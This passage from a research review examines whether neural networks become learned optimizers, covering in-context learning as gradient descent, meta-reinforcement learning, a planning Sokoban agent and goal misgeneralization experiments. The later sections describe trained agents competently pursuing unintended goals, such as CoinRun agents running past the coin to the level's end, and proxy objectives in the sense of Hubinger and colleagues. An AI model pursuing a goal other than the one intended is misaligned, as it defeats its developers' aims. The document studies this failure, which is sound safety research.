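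This persistence may not be a defect in the learned algorithm. If every training prompt has one rule, all the examples in a prompt are relevant, and a good learner should use them all. Least squares does this too, so given ten examples of $y=x$ and then ten of $y=3x$ with similar inputs, it fits roughly $y=2x$, which is wrong for both. Rød and colleagues leave a comparison with standard regression methods to future work, so we can't tell how much of the interference exceeds what any learner that assumes one rule per prompt would show. The Bayesian account doesn't help much either, because a prompt that changes its rule halfway may be impossible under every concept in training.

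### Biases about rules and proxy objectives

These built-in biases partly resemble the proxy objectives that Hubinger and colleagues describe. The film and restaurant reviews, like the mazes with red doors, fit more than one rule, and in both cases something other than the evidence determines which rule the learner uses.

But a bias about which rule is likely differs from a preference about outcomes. The maze agent acts to reach red things, whereas GPT-3's bias towards sentiment only affects which labelling rule it infers. Nothing in these experiments suggests that GPT-3 would try to make reviews more positive or the labels easier to predict. Evidence about the intended rule can also correct such a bias, at least in principle. When Si and colleagues explained the examples, the instruction-trained model followed the other rule 34 percentage points more often on average. By contrast, learning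 that the reward was for doors would not by itself stop an agent from seeking red things.

The bias can also have different origins. In the regression experiments, training scores the model's guesses after the first few examples, when many rules still fit, so the base objective directly rewards a bias towards small weights. The maze training, by contrast, did not settle whether the agent should choose doors or red things. Something similar may be true of GPT-3's weaker biases, but nobody has traced them to its training data, and Si and colleagues say they don't know how these biases arise.

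The difference between a belief and a goal matters less once a system acts on what it infers. Suppose an assistant infers from a few ambiguous examples what its user wants, then pursues it over many steps. Its bias about which rule is likely now determines which outcome it works towards, although further evidence could still change that inference. The models in these experiments only predicted numbers, states and labels, so the results don't show how readily such an assistant would change course.

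## Whether pretrained language models learn from prompts by gradient descent

Most of the evidence for learned optimizers so far comes from small transformers that researchers trained on numerical regression problems. Language models train on text, and their developers don't set out to teach them regression. If language models also ran gradient descent on the examples in a prompt, some widely used AI systems would contain learned optimizers that nobody intended. The evidence that they do is much weaker than the evidence from regression.

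The question is difficult partly because "gradient descent" has two meanings in this debate. Von Oswald and colleagues meant that the forward pass fits a small model, such as a linear rule, that exists only in the network's activations. Other researchers mean that examples in a prompt change a language model the way training on them would. *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (Deutch, Magar and colleagues, 2023) points out this confusion and calls the second claim the strong correspondence. The second claim is far more demanding because the gradient of a linear rule is a one-line formula, while the gradient of a language model runs through all of its layers.

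### Attention written as fine-tuning

*Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?* (Dai, Sun and colleagues, 2022) presents the best-known argument for the strong correspondence. It describes in-context learning as implicit fine-tuning. Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further on a new task.

Their algebra starts from linear attention, whose output for a query $q$ is the sum of $v_s(k_s\cdot q)$ over the tokens in the prompt. Separating the tokens of the worked examples from the rest gives

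$$o=(W_0+\Delta W)\,q,\qquad W_0=\sum_{s\,\in\,\text{rest}}v_s k_s^{\top},\qquad \Delta W=\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{examples}}v_i k_i^{\top}$$

Without examples, attention would apply only $W_0$, so the examples seem to add an update, $\Delta W$. Gradient descent changes the weights of an ordinary linear layer by a sum of the same form, $\sum_i e_i x_i^{\top}$, where $x_i$ is a training input and $e_i$ is its error signal, scaled by the learning rate. Dai and colleagues therefore call the value vectors "meta-gradients".

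But a value vector, unlike an error signal, doesn't have to depend on the error. For the earlier pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), with the inputs as keys, setting each value to 0.2 times the answer gives an update of 2, which is the gradient step from the regression experiments. If the value matrix instead produces 7 for every example, the update is $7\cdot1+7\cdot2=21$, and the output for the query 3 is 63. This output also has the form $(W_0+\Delta W)q$, even though the update ignores the answers and doesn't reduce the error on them.

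In the regression experiments, researchers inspected the trained weights and found that these produced the right values. Dai and colleagues' algebra, by contrast, holds for any linear attention layer, even one with random weights. It also leaves out the softmax, a limitation they acknowledge.

### How closely prompting resembles fine-tuning

Dai and colleagues also compared the two procedures in two real GPT-style models, with 1.3 and 2.7 billion weights, on six classification tasks. Each model either read up to 32 labelled examples in its prompt or took one gradient step on each of the same examples, in the same order. The gradient steps changed only the matrices that produce keys and values.

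Putting examples in the prompt corrected 86% of the mistakes that fine-tuning corrected in the smaller model, and 89% in the larger. The researchers also compared how the two procedures changed the output of every attention layer, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for changes in the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones. The similarity averaged 0.186 for the smaller model and 0.225 for the larger, whereas random changes scored about 0.

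These results are weaker than they look. On one sentiment task, the smaller model with examples in its prompt answered 92.7% of all items correctly, so we would expect it to get about that share of fine-tuning's corrections right, and it got 91.8%. On some other tasks this share was well above the model's overall accuracy, which is some evidence of a similarity between prompting and fine-tuning. Random changes are also too easy a comparison. They usually make a model worse, while prompting and fine-tuning both make it better, and two helpful changes may resemble each other whatever produced them. Dai and colleagues list other shared properties, such as the order of the examples and the restriction to keys and values, but they designed the fine-tuning to have these properties.

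Prompting and fine-tuning differed widely in accuracy. Prompting was more accurate than fine-tuning in 11 of the 12 comparisons, and on that sentiment task the smaller model scored 92.7% with prompting and 73.9% with fine-tuning.

Gradient descent often works better with momentum, which averages recent gradients, so Dai and colleagues then added a running average of past value vectors to attention. This raised a small model's average accuracy on six tasks from 51.9% to 54.7%. The analogy may have led to a useful change, but the gain is poor evidence that attention was already doing gradient descent. The running average gives more weight to recent tokens, and Dai and colleagues note that such a bias already helps language models.

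Deutch and colleagues repeated the comparison on the 1.3-billion-weight model and added a missing control, the same network before training. An untrained network can't learn from a prompt, so any similarity it shows has to come from the architecture or from the measure. They also tested a network that kept only its trained embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens) and normalization layers. Averaged over the five tasks for which they report all three networks, the similarities were as follows:

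| Network | Changes in attention output | Changes in attention weights |
|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.09 | 0.22 |
| Trained embeddings only | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Untrained | 0.09 | 0.15 |

Deutch and colleagues conclude that untrained models do at least as well as trained ones. This is true for the attention outputs, but the fully trained model had the most similar attention weights on three of the five tasks. Their control removes most, but perhaps not all, of the support for the strong correspondence.

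Deutch and colleagues also found that the original measure can make unrelated changes look similar. Dai and colleagues rescaled every output vector to length 1 before subtracting the starting vector, $z$. Suppose prompting and fine-tuning each add unrelated noise to $z$, and the noise is $\sqrt3$ times as long as $z$. Each result is then twice as long as $z$, so after rescaling it contains only half of $z$. Both changes therefore include the loss of half of $z$, which gives them a cosine similarity of 0.25, higher than either average that Dai and colleagues reported. When Deutch and colleagues dropped the rescaling, the average for the smaller model fell from 0.187 to 0.102.

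A more basic reason to doubt that a forward pass imitates fine-tuning is that information reaches the layers in a different order. Fine-tuning computes gradients from the output backwards, so the update to an early layer depends on the layers after it, whereas in a forward pass a layer receives information only from the layers before it. Deutch and colleagues tried a version of gradient descent that follows the forward order, in which each layer makes its own prediction of the next token and learns only from its own error. Similarity rose to 0.167 for the attention outputs, and from 0.267 to 0.336 for the attention weights.

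This is an improvement, but the similarities are still low, and the researchers could not rule out side effects of their version, such as its larger updates. They mention a proof that a transformer can simulate the training of a smaller transformer inside its forward pass, but say they know of no sign that real models do this.

### Objections from the order of the examples and the training data

*Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (Shen, Mishra and Khashabi, 2024) objects to both versions of the claim. It argues that most of the regression research shows what a transformer can do after being trained to learn in context, whereas language models acquire this ability as a by-product of predicting text. The sequence experiments of von Oswald and colleagues are closer to language modelling, because those models were also trained only to predict what comes next. But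 every sequence followed a hidden rule that the model had to estimate, unlike most text.

The tasks also differ. In a regression prompt, the examples contain all the information needed for the answer. In the prompt "Japan: yen, India: rupee, Mexico:", the first two pairs don't contain enough information to produce "peso". The model must have learned that fact in pretraining, and the examples mainly indicate which fact to give. An account based on gradient descent would have to explain what the model fits here and how it turns countries and currencies into a problem with an error to reduce, and nobody has done this in any detail.

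Shen and colleagues also object to the hand-built weights. In von Oswald and colleagues' construction, the query and key matrices are nearly all zeros. At the size of LLaMA-7B, an open model with 7 billion weights, more than 99.99% of the entries would have to be zero, but the model's real matrices have far fewer zeros. The construction also divides by the number of examples, which changes from prompt to prompt while the weights stay fixed.

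These objections seem less serious. The number of zeros depends on the choice of coordinates, so a network that spreads inputs and answers across the whole vector could do the same computation with dense matrices. Dividing by the number of examples only sets the step size, and training adjusts that size to suit the training prompts. Von Oswald and colleagues also found nearly the same weights by training, at least for a single linear layer.

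Their more interesting argument is about order. Standard gradient descent averages the error over all the examples, so their order makes no difference, but order does affect a language model's answers. Suppose two noisy examples give the answers 2 and 4 for the same input, 1. With a step size of 0.5, one step on the average error moves a weight from 0 to 1.5. If the learner instead takes a separate step on each example, the weight ends at 2.5 when the answer 4 comes last and at 2 when it comes first.

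So order sensitivity rules out only the version of gradient descent that averages over the examples, as Deutch and colleagues reply, and Dai and colleagues had used separate steps. Shen and colleagues also tested separate steps, using eight news-classification examples in ten different orders. LLaMA-7B's output probabilities varied considerably more across orders when the examples were in the prompt than when the model was trained on them with stochastic gradient descent or Adam, a common variant. This is good evidence against the strong correspondence. It is weaker evidence against a small fitted model in the activations, because a token in a language model can attend only to earlier tokens, so any algorithm running inside the forward pass would process the examples differently if their order changed.

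Their main experiment compared prompting with fine-tuning on one to eight examples from four classification tasks. They fine-tuned either all of LLaMA-7B or just the value matrix of one layer, which they guessed might contain a small inner model. They measured accuracy, how many of the ten most probable next tokens the two procedures shared, and how closely the probabilities of those shared tokens matched. Prompting and fine-tuning differed clearly on all three measures. Two prompts with the same examples in different orders gave much more similar results.

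However, models fine-tuned with different learning rates and training lengths mostly had few top tokens in common. If gradient descent runs don't match each other on this measure, a poor match with prompting is little evidence about which algorithm prompting uses. The fine-tuning also ran for 200 passes over a handful of examples, so it probably overfitted. Fine-tuned models reached 42% accuracy on news classification with eight examples and 69% with 512. The value matrix of one layer was a reasonable place to look for an inner model, but Shen and colleagues say that searching all the possibilities was not feasible. They conclude that the equivalence remains an open hypothesis, which seems about right.

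They also point out that adding "Think step by step" to a prompt can improve a model's answers. Such a prompt contains no examples and therefore no errors to reduce, so gradient descent can't fully explain how prompts help.

### Context as an implicit weight update

In 2025, a different piece of algebra revived the idea that a prompt changes a model's weights, this time without dropping the softmax. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, considered the feed-forward network that follows an attention layer. Let $a$ be the vector that attention passes on when the prompt has no examples, $a+\delta$ the vector with examples, and $W$ the first weight matrix of the feed-forward network. The network computes $W(a+\delta)$. It would get the same result from the original vector $a$ if its weights changed by

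$$\Delta W=\frac{(W\delta)\,a^{\top}}{\lVert a\rVert^2},\qquad\text{because}\qquad (W+\Delta W)\,a=Wa+W\delta$$

Suppose $W$ is the single number 3 and the examples raise attention's output from 2 to 5. The product then rises from 6 to 15. Changing the weight to 7.5 would also give 15 from the original 2. For vectors, $\Delta W$ is a matrix of rank one, so it changes how the layer responds to only one direction of its input. In a full transformer block, the attention output also bypasses the feed-forward network, so the block also needs a correction to a bias term.

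Other researchers have extended the result to more realistic networks. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Innocenti and Achour, 2025) covers every position in the sequence and blocks beyond the first, and tests the extended version on linear regression. *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues, 2025) adapts the result to the designs of current open models and checks it on Gemma 3 and Falcon. In one test, the prompt was a request for a weather forecast for Mars in the voice of an annoyed robot. Gemma with changed weights and no prompt produced the same tokens as Gemma with its original weights and the prompt, as long as the arithmetic was precise enough.

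The identity is correct, but it doesn't show which algorithm the model runs. Goldwaser and colleagues calculate the new weights by running the model with the full prompt, recording what each layer produces, and solving for weights that reproduce those results. The weight change therefore describes what the prompt did, and nobody can calculate it until the model has processed the prompt in the usual way. Infinitely many other weight changes would reproduce the same results.

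The update also differs from token to token. Suppose that, for the next token, the examples raise attention's output from 4 to 5. A weight of 3.75 would reproduce this effect without the examples, but the earlier weight of 7.5 would give 30 instead of 15. In ordinary training, one set of new weights has to work for every later input, which is a large part of what we mean by learning a task. Dherin and colleagues did find a single update that approximates a prompt's effect across many queries, but only in a one-layer transformer trained on linear regression.

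They also write the updates from successive tokens as steps of gradient descent. In a remark, they concede that any series of additions to the weights has this form. If a step adds $G$ to the weights, and $h$ is the step size, then it is a gradient step on the loss

$$L(W)=-\frac1h\operatorname{trace}(G^{\top}W)$$

whatever $G$ happens to be. The formula applies to any prompt and to any network, even an untrained one. Someone has to know the update before they can write down this loss, so the loss can't help to predict the update, and no possible behaviour could fail to reduce it. A mesa-objective in the 2019 sense is very different, because the network uses it to choose between outputs and could choose badly by its own standard.

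Given the concession in the earlier paper, Goldwaser and colleagues go too far when they say that the updates are more than a rearrangement of the algebra because they can be written exactly as gradient descent. They are more careful when discussing limitations, where they say that the equivalence doesn't imply that a transformer executes this learning algorithm.

Dherin and colleagues offer better evidence from an experiment. They compared the implicit updates of a transformer trained on linear regression with real fine-tuning of the same weights on the same examples. Both reduced the error on a new query in much the same way, and the two sets of updates pointed in similar directions. The comparison could have failed, because fine-tuning uses a loss chosen in advance. But the network was again trained on regression, where there is already good evidence of gradient descent.

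Prompting and fine-tuning do not appear to be equivalent in practice. *Can Gradient Descent Simulate Prompting?* (2025) tries to make gradient updates act more like prompts, which would be unnecessary if they already did. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting In-Context Learning* (2026) starts from findings that fine-tuning a model on one task can damage its ability to learn others from a prompt.

### Induction heads and function vectors

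Researchers looking for mechanisms inside language models have mostly found something other than gradient descent. The best-known candidate is the induction head, the match-and-copy circuit that begins with token binding. According to Dai and colleagues' summary of Olsson and colleagues (2022), these heads also respond to abstract patterns and drive in-context learning.

Suppose a prompt contains labeled film reviews, and an induction head matches reviews by meaning instead of exact wording. For a new positive review, it would find the earlier positive reviews and copy their label. The head doesn't need to fit a rule or compute an error, but in a single layer this process hardly differs from the vote among similar examples that Dragutinović and colleagues describe as a step of kernel gradient descent.

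Only a stack of layers could distinguish the two accounts. Language models seem to refine their predictions from layer to layer, since a readout from a middle layer can often predict the next token reasonably well. A related method, the tuned lens, trains a separate linear readout for each layer. Blaine, who runs AI Safety Tokyo, reasonably doubts that the tuned lens shows that the model itself predicts iteratively, because a trained readout has the same weakness as any other probe. Even if the model does refine its predictions, that wouldn't show that its layers reduce an error on the examples in the prompt.

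Function vectors are another candidate. According to Dherin and colleagues, Todd and colleagues (2023) extracted compact vectors representing a task from the outputs of particular attention heads. When they inserted such a vector into a model processing unrelated text, the model carried out the task. Hendel and colleagues (2023) showed that a vector extracted from a prompt can replace the examples in that prompt. In the currency prompt, such a vector would represent something like "give the currency of this country", and later layers would supply "peso" from what the model learned in training.

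This evidence comes from interventions, so it is stronger than a similarity score. If inserting the vector makes the model do the task, the vector must carry task information the model can use. Gibson and colleagues found a similar mechanism in their small transformers, where the vector selected one of the Markov chains from training.

Several procedures could produce a function vector. A network might select it from tasks learned in training, average it from the examples, or compute it by reducing an error. If a network fitted a linear rule by gradient descent and stored the weights in its activations, moving those activations to another prompt would also transfer the task. Function vectors therefore count against the idea that every prompt amounts to fine-tuning the whole model, but they are compatible with a small optimizer that computes the vector.

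### Do the labels matter?

Any learner that fits the examples must use their labels. If half of the labels in a set of film reviews are wrong, a model trained on them by gradient descent learns almost nothing from the labels. According to Dherin and colleagues, however, Min and colleagues (2022) found that replacing the labels in prompts with random ones did not greatly reduce language models' accuracy. This suggests that the examples mostly helped the models recognize a familiar task, perhaps by showing the kind of text to expect and the possible answers. Xie and colleagues' Bayesian account explains this more easily than gradient descent does.

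Wei and colleagues later switched labels systematically, so that a positive review was labeled "negative" and a negative one "positive." A model that only recognizes the task should keep giving the usual answers, while one that learns from the examples should reverse them. The result depended on model size, with larger models beginning to learn from the switched labels.

Random and switched labels test slightly different things. Random labels contain no rule, so a learner with good prior knowledge should ignore them, and ignoring them doesn't prove that it can't learn. Switched labels contain a consistent rule that contradicts the model's training, so the model can follow it only by using the link between inputs and labels in the prompt. Both results can be correct if models combine what they already know with what the prompt shows, and if larger models give the prompt more weight. GPT-3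 behaved rather like this in Si and colleagues' experiments, where it often kept to its preferred rule when half of the examples contradicted it.

The evidence from labels therefore makes it likely that large language models do some learning from prompts, but it doesn't favour gradient descent over other kinds of learning. An induction head that copies labels from similar reviews would also follow switched labels, as would a kernel vote or a Bayesian learner with a suitable prior.

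### Evidence from newer models

Most of these experiments used models that are now old and small, and larger models seem to use their prompts differently, so the results may not apply to them. Research since 2025 has not settled the question. *Beyond the Black Box* lists in-context learning among the large language model phenomena that are hard to explain within a single theory. The tests on Gemma 3 and Falcon confirm an identity that would hold whatever algorithm the models used.

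Giving the model something explicit to optimize is more informative. Kaneko and Baldwin (2026), in *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient*, studied prompts that contain a model's earlier outputs and scores for their quality. Language models can improve their outputs over several rounds of such feedback. Kaneko and Baldwin show that attention with suitable weights can combine the earlier outputs in proportion to their scores. This resembles policy gradient methods in reinforcement learning, which make an action more likely the more reward it earned. The match is exact only under simplifying conditions.

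In tests on several language models, the scores shifted the outputs towards the best-rated examples, and attention weights rose with the scores. So the models use the scores, which the prompt supplies and which could differ from anything in the training objective. But a model that imitates the highest-rated example would produce both results. A further test could use scores that reward something unusual that none of the examples does very well. An imitator should stay close to the best example, while a model that optimizes the score should go beyond it.

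## Reinforcement learning agents that learn, plan or pursue the wrong goal

A reinforcement learning agent has much more opportunity to pursue a wrong goal than a model that only makes predictions, because the agent's actions change what happens next.

Researchers have shown that trained agents can keep learning while their weights are fixed, form plans internally, and competently pursue a goal nobody intended. These findings come from different experiments, and none implies the others. For example, an agent can learn from its rewards without planning ahead, and an agent that does neither can still competently pursue the wrong goal.

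### Learning from rewards with frozen weights

The recurrent-network agents of 2016 could already adapt to a new task while their weights stayed fixed. Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues at DeepMind studied this ability more closely in *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system* (2018) and argued that the brain works in a similar way.

Their network had only 48 memory units in most of the experiments. Like the earlier networks, it received its previous action and reward along with each observation, and it produced an action and an estimate of future reward. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the weights over thousands of episodes. Each episode used a new version of the task and started with the network's memory reset.

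The simplest task was a two-armed bandit. In each episode, the network chose between two arms 100 times, and each arm's probability of giving a reward changed from one episode to the next. After training, the researchers froze the weights and gave the network new bandits. It tried both arms and gradually settled on the better one, taking longer when the probabilities were 0.6 and 0.4 than when they were 0.75 and 0.25. It learned about as efficiently as algorithms designed for the problem. Since the weights were frozen, this learning must take place in the network's activations.

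The network's learned strategy also depended on which bandits it had trained on. In one version of the task, the two arms' probabilities of winning always added up to 1. Suppose all probabilities are equally likely at first, and a player tries the left arm once and wins nothing. The player's estimate for the left arm should fall from 1/2 to 1/3. If the arms are independent, the estimate for the right arm stays at 1/2, but if their probabilities add up to 1, it rises to 2/3. A network trained on these linked arms found the better arm faster than a network trained on independent arms.

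Wang and colleagues then measured how quickly the network changes its mind. A simple model of learning updates the estimated value $V$ of an action after each reward $r$:

$$V\leftarrow V+\alpha\,(r-V)$$

With $\alpha=0.4$, a reward of 1 moves an estimate of 0.5 to 0.7. The researchers fitted this model to the network's choices in a task that alternated between stable periods and volatile ones, in which the better arm switched every 25 trials. The fitted $\alpha$ was higher in volatile periods, when old evidence is less useful. It was also orders of magnitude larger than the training algorithm's learning rate of 0.00005, but this comparison has limited meaning because $\alpha$ applies to estimates of value and the training rate applies to network weights.

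A two-step task provides better evidence that the learned algorithm differs from the one that trained it. The agent first chooses left or right. Left leads to state A 80% of the time and to state B otherwise, and right does the reverse. Each state gives a reward with a probability that changes occasionally. Suppose the agent goes left, lands in B and gets a reward. A model-free learner, which only strengthens whatever came before a reward, becomes more likely to go left again. A model-based learner uses the fact that right usually leads to B, so it becomes more likely to go right.

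The training algorithm was model-free, but the trained network behaved like a model-based learner. Its reward prediction errors, the differences between the reward it expected and the reward it got, closely matched those of a model-based algorithm ($r^2=0.89$) and barely matched those of a model-free one. This doesn't show that the network searches through possible futures, because it could instead remember which state has recently given rewards and have a learned response for each case.

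In the 1940s, the psychologist Harry Harlow showed monkeys two unfamiliar objects, one of which hid food, six times in a row before replacing both. With practice, the monkeys learned to guess on the first trial and choose correctly on the other five. Wang and colleagues recreated this task with pictures on a simulated screen. Trained networks learned the same strategy and applied it to pictures they had never seen. But only 14 of the 50 networks reached the highest level of performance, so this kind of training doesn't reliably produce networks that learn this way.

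AI safety researchers later argued on a forum about whether these results were evidence of mesa-optimization or just what reinforcement learning theory would predict. Either way, the results reveal little about the network's goals. The network received the same kind of reward after training as during it, in tasks with the same structure, so a different goal would rarely have led to different behavior.

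### The comparison with the brain

In the standard account of reward learning, the brain chemical dopamine carries a reward prediction error, which strengthens or weakens connections between neurons. But neurons in the prefrontal cortex also track recent actions and rewards and seem to compute values from them, as if this region had its own learning algorithm. Wang and colleagues propose that dopamine trains the prefrontal cortex by slowly adjusting its connections, and that the region's activity then implements a second, faster learning algorithm.

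To support this, they simulated six sets of experiments on animals and people. Researchers had recorded from monkeys' prefrontal neurons while the monkeys chose between two targets for juice, and units in the trained network encoded the same variables as those neurons. In the task with stable and volatile periods, people had also learned faster during the volatile ones, and about 37% of the network's units tracked the volatility.

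The last simulation by Wang and colleagues models an experiment in which other researchers stimulated dopamine release in rats when a lever failed to deliver food, and the rats came to prefer that lever. The network in this simulation receives the prediction error as an input instead of the reward. When Wang and colleagues artificially raised this input, the network's preferences shifted in the same direction, although its weights were frozen. So within an episode, the network learns from the signal it receives, even when that signal no longer matches the actual reward. This looks more like learning from false information than pursuing a wrong goal, because the network had no other information about the reward.

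The matches with the brain are qualitative, and a network trained on an animal's task may resemble the animal simply because both have become good at it. The theory can be tested, though. It predicts that disrupting dopamine signals early in training would prevent model-based behaviour from developing, and that damage to the prefrontal cortex would remove the model-based part of the dopamine signal.

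### Transformers that learn from their own trial and error

Wang and colleagues trained their network to earn reward. In algorithm distillation, a transformer trains only to imitate, yet it ends up learning from rewards as well. Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), who introduced the method in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, first ran ordinary reinforcement learning algorithms on many separate tasks and saved everything that happened, from the first clumsy attempts to the final skilled ones. They then trained the transformer to predict each action from the history before it:

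$$\mathcal L(\theta)=-\sum_{n}\sum_{t}\log P_\theta\big(a_t^{(n)}\mid h_{t-1}^{(n)},\,o_t^{(n)}\big)$$

Here $n$ counts the tasks, $o_t$ is the current observation, and $h_{t-1}$ is the record of earlier observations, actions and rewards. The record has to span several episodes so that the original algorithm visibly improves within it. A model can then predict the algorithm's next action well only by working out what a slightly better player would do.

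In one task, called Dark Room, the agent starts at the centre of a 9 by 9 grid and has 20 steps to find a goal square. It knows its own position but can locate the goal only by getting a reward there. With its weights fixed, the trained transformer explored a new room and, once it had found the goal, could use the record of that episode to return. It also learned in a version with an invisible key and an invisible door, which allows 6,561 tasks, and in a three-dimensional maze that it saw as images. It needed less experience than the algorithms it had imitated.

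The base objective in this experiment is accurate imitation, and reward appears only as data in the history. The model's behaviour still improves as measured by reward, because the algorithms it copied were optimizing for reward. A learner's apparent objective can therefore come from its training data instead of its loss. A transformer trained on the histories of agents that improved at something else would presumably improve at that too.

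Laskin and colleagues ran one test in which a habit learned in training becomes harmful. In a bandit with ten arms, the rewards were mostly on odd-numbered arms in 95% of training tasks and mostly on even-numbered arms in 95% of test tasks. Algorithm distillation performed better after this switch than RL², the method of Duan and colleagues, though both did well on bandits like those in training. A low score on this test could mean that an agent strongly expects rewards from odd arms, that it learns slowly, or that it prefers odd arms regardless of reward. Only the last would be a wrong goal, and total reward can't distinguish it from the other two.

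In *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023) trained a "decision-pretrained transformer" without using learning histories. They gave it a set of past interactions with a task and a current state, and trained it to predict the best action in that state. They knew the best action because they had generated the task. After training, the model can start a new task with no data, choose an action, add the result to its context and repeat.

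The model isn't explicitly trained to explore, but it explores about as well as algorithms designed to do so. Suppose the results so far make it 70% likely that arm A is the best and 30% likely that arm B is. A model that predicts the best arm well will give these probabilities. If it samples its action from them, it tries B 30% of the time and learns more about it. Lee and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, this is equivalent to Thompson sampling, an established method that randomly draws a version of the task that fits the data and acts as if it were true. On five-armed bandits with existing data, their model matched Thompson sampling and beat the rule of picking the arm with the highest average so far.

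We should be careful about inferring goals from behaviour. The decision-pretrained transformer only estimates which action is best, and it explores because the researchers chose to sample from those estimates. Yet it behaves like an agent that wants reward, trying different actions and then settling on those that yield high reward. *Transformers as Decision Makers* (2023) treats this model as a special case of a general scheme in which a transformer learns to imitate an expert algorithm from data that another algorithm collected.

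These methods have practical limits. *N-Gram Induction Heads for In-Context RL* (2024) points out that algorithm distillation can require thousands of training runs to produce its histories, and that the ability to learn in context can fade as training continues, much as it did in the Markov chain models of Gibson and colleagues. More recent research applies similar ideas to language models. Jiang and colleagues (2025) report, in the words of their title, that "Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents", and Kaneko and Baldwin use prompts with scored outputs.

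### A network that plans in Sokoban

Unlike these studies, *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) looked inside an agent for a plan. The agent plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in an 8 by 8 grid. The player can't pull boxes, so one careless move can make a level unsolvable.

The agent was a recurrent network that updated its memory three times before each move. It learned through reinforcement learning over 250 million steps, with no built-in model of the game or planning procedure. Earlier researchers had noticed that such agents play better when they get extra time before moving. This suggests planning, but other mechanisms could also explain the improvement.

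To test a guess about how the agent might store a plan, Bush and colleagues trained a linear probe to predict, for each square, whether the agent would later push a box off it, and in which direction. They trained a second probe to predict the direction from which the agent would next step onto the square. The network's memory has the same layout as the board, so each probe could work from the 32 numbers at a single position. These probes did far better than probes given only the board. When the predictions were drawn as arrows, they mostly formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

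The routes also changed as the agent computed. In the researchers' examples, the network extended several routes at a time, forward from boxes and backward from targets. Sometimes it replaced a blocked short route with a longer one, or assigned a box to a different target. When the researchers made the agent wait for five moves, the probes' predictions of what it would do became steadily more accurate. Bush and colleagues interpret this as the plan getting better, but it shows only that the plan gets closer to what the agent will do, which could also happen if the agent were settling on a bad plan. Their case is stronger because, across versions of the agent saved during training, the benefit from extra time appeared along with these representations.

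To check whether the network uses these representations, they tried to change the agent's plan. They built levels with a short route and a long route, then added vectors from the probes to the network's memory to mark the short route as "never" and point the agent towards the long one. An intervention counted as a success if the agent solved the level by the long route. The table shows the success rates in percent, with random vectors of similar size as a control.

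| Layer | Agent's route, probe vectors | Agent's route, random vectors | Box's route, probe vectors | Box's route, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

The random vectors had very uneven effects, but the probe vectors worked much better in every layer. This is good evidence that the network acts on the plan it represents.

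Of the networks discussed so far, this one probably comes closest to the 2019 definition of an optimizer, because it appears to compare possible plans before choosing one. But the definition also requires an explicitly represented objective for scoring those plans, and Bush and colleagues did not look for one. Their evidence that the network evaluates plans consists of examples in which it abandons bad ones. When they tested it on unfamiliar levels, including some with extra boxes or with walls that appear and disappear, it still formed plans. Reward in all of these tests depended only on getting boxes onto targets, so a planner with a slightly different goal could have passed them all.

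### Running past the coin

The best-known experiments on wrong goals use CoinRun, a simple platform game. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced the original version, in which the agent starts on the far left, avoids obstacles and monsters, and collects a coin on the far right, its only reward. An agent could therefore do equally well by going for the coin or by going to the end of the level. Hubinger and colleagues' mazes with red doors have the same ambiguity.

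In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on 100,000 game levels with a coin at the end, then moved the coin to random places. The agents still jumped over obstacles and dodged monsters, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. This is goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them for something other than the intended goal.

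Raw success rates can be misleading because an agent can get the coin without pursuing it. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023) reports that the trained agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The difference may only reflect the trained agent's greater skill at staying alive. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) made the coin invisible and found that their agent earned almost the same reward as before, because it was mostly bumping into coins on its way to the end of the level.

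Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in 2% of training levels greatly improved the agents' behaviour, and more variety helped further. When Shah and colleagues placed the coin anywhere in the last fifth of each level, the agent learned to find coins everywhere. Agents trained to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze needed more variety, and kept relying on the cheese's location until the region where it could appear in training was quite large.

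In another maze, agents trained to reach a yellow line then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. They chose the gem 89% of the time. It's hard to call this a mistake, since nothing in training showed whether colour or shape mattered. In a third game, agents earned rewards for opening chests with keys, and keys were scarce in training. When keys were plentiful, the agents went out of their way to collect them all, although half were useless. Collecting keys may have been easier to learn because the agents had more occasions to do it, much as Hubinger and colleagues had expected of proxies.

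Langosco and colleagues also investigated which goal the CoinRun agent had learned. The agent was trained with an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates future reward. The critic gave high values to positions near the wall at the end of a level, and the coin made no noticeable difference. The researchers then made the wall permeable. An actor that shared the critic's goal should have stopped at the wall, but the agent ran straight through it all 114 times it got there. The actor had apparently learned to move right and the critic to value the wall. Neither had learned the intended goal, and predicting the agent's behavior from the critic's values would have given the wrong answer.

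To distinguish a wrong goal from simple incompetence, the researchers proposed comparing two explanations of an agent's path, $\tau$. One averages over agents pursuing every possible reward function $R$, and the other over "devices" $d$, which respond to what is in front of them in fixed ways:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)=\sum_R p(\tau\mid R)\,\eta(R),\qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)=\sum_d p(\tau\mid d)\,\eta(d)$$

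The weights $\eta$ are the prior probabilities of each possibility. If the first explanation fits better but the agent earns little of the intended reward, the failure counts as goal misgeneralization. In a small grid world, this test assigned a 0.9999 probability of goal-directedness to a path leading to the goal's old location and 0.07 to a random path. The researchers generated these paths themselves. The method quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

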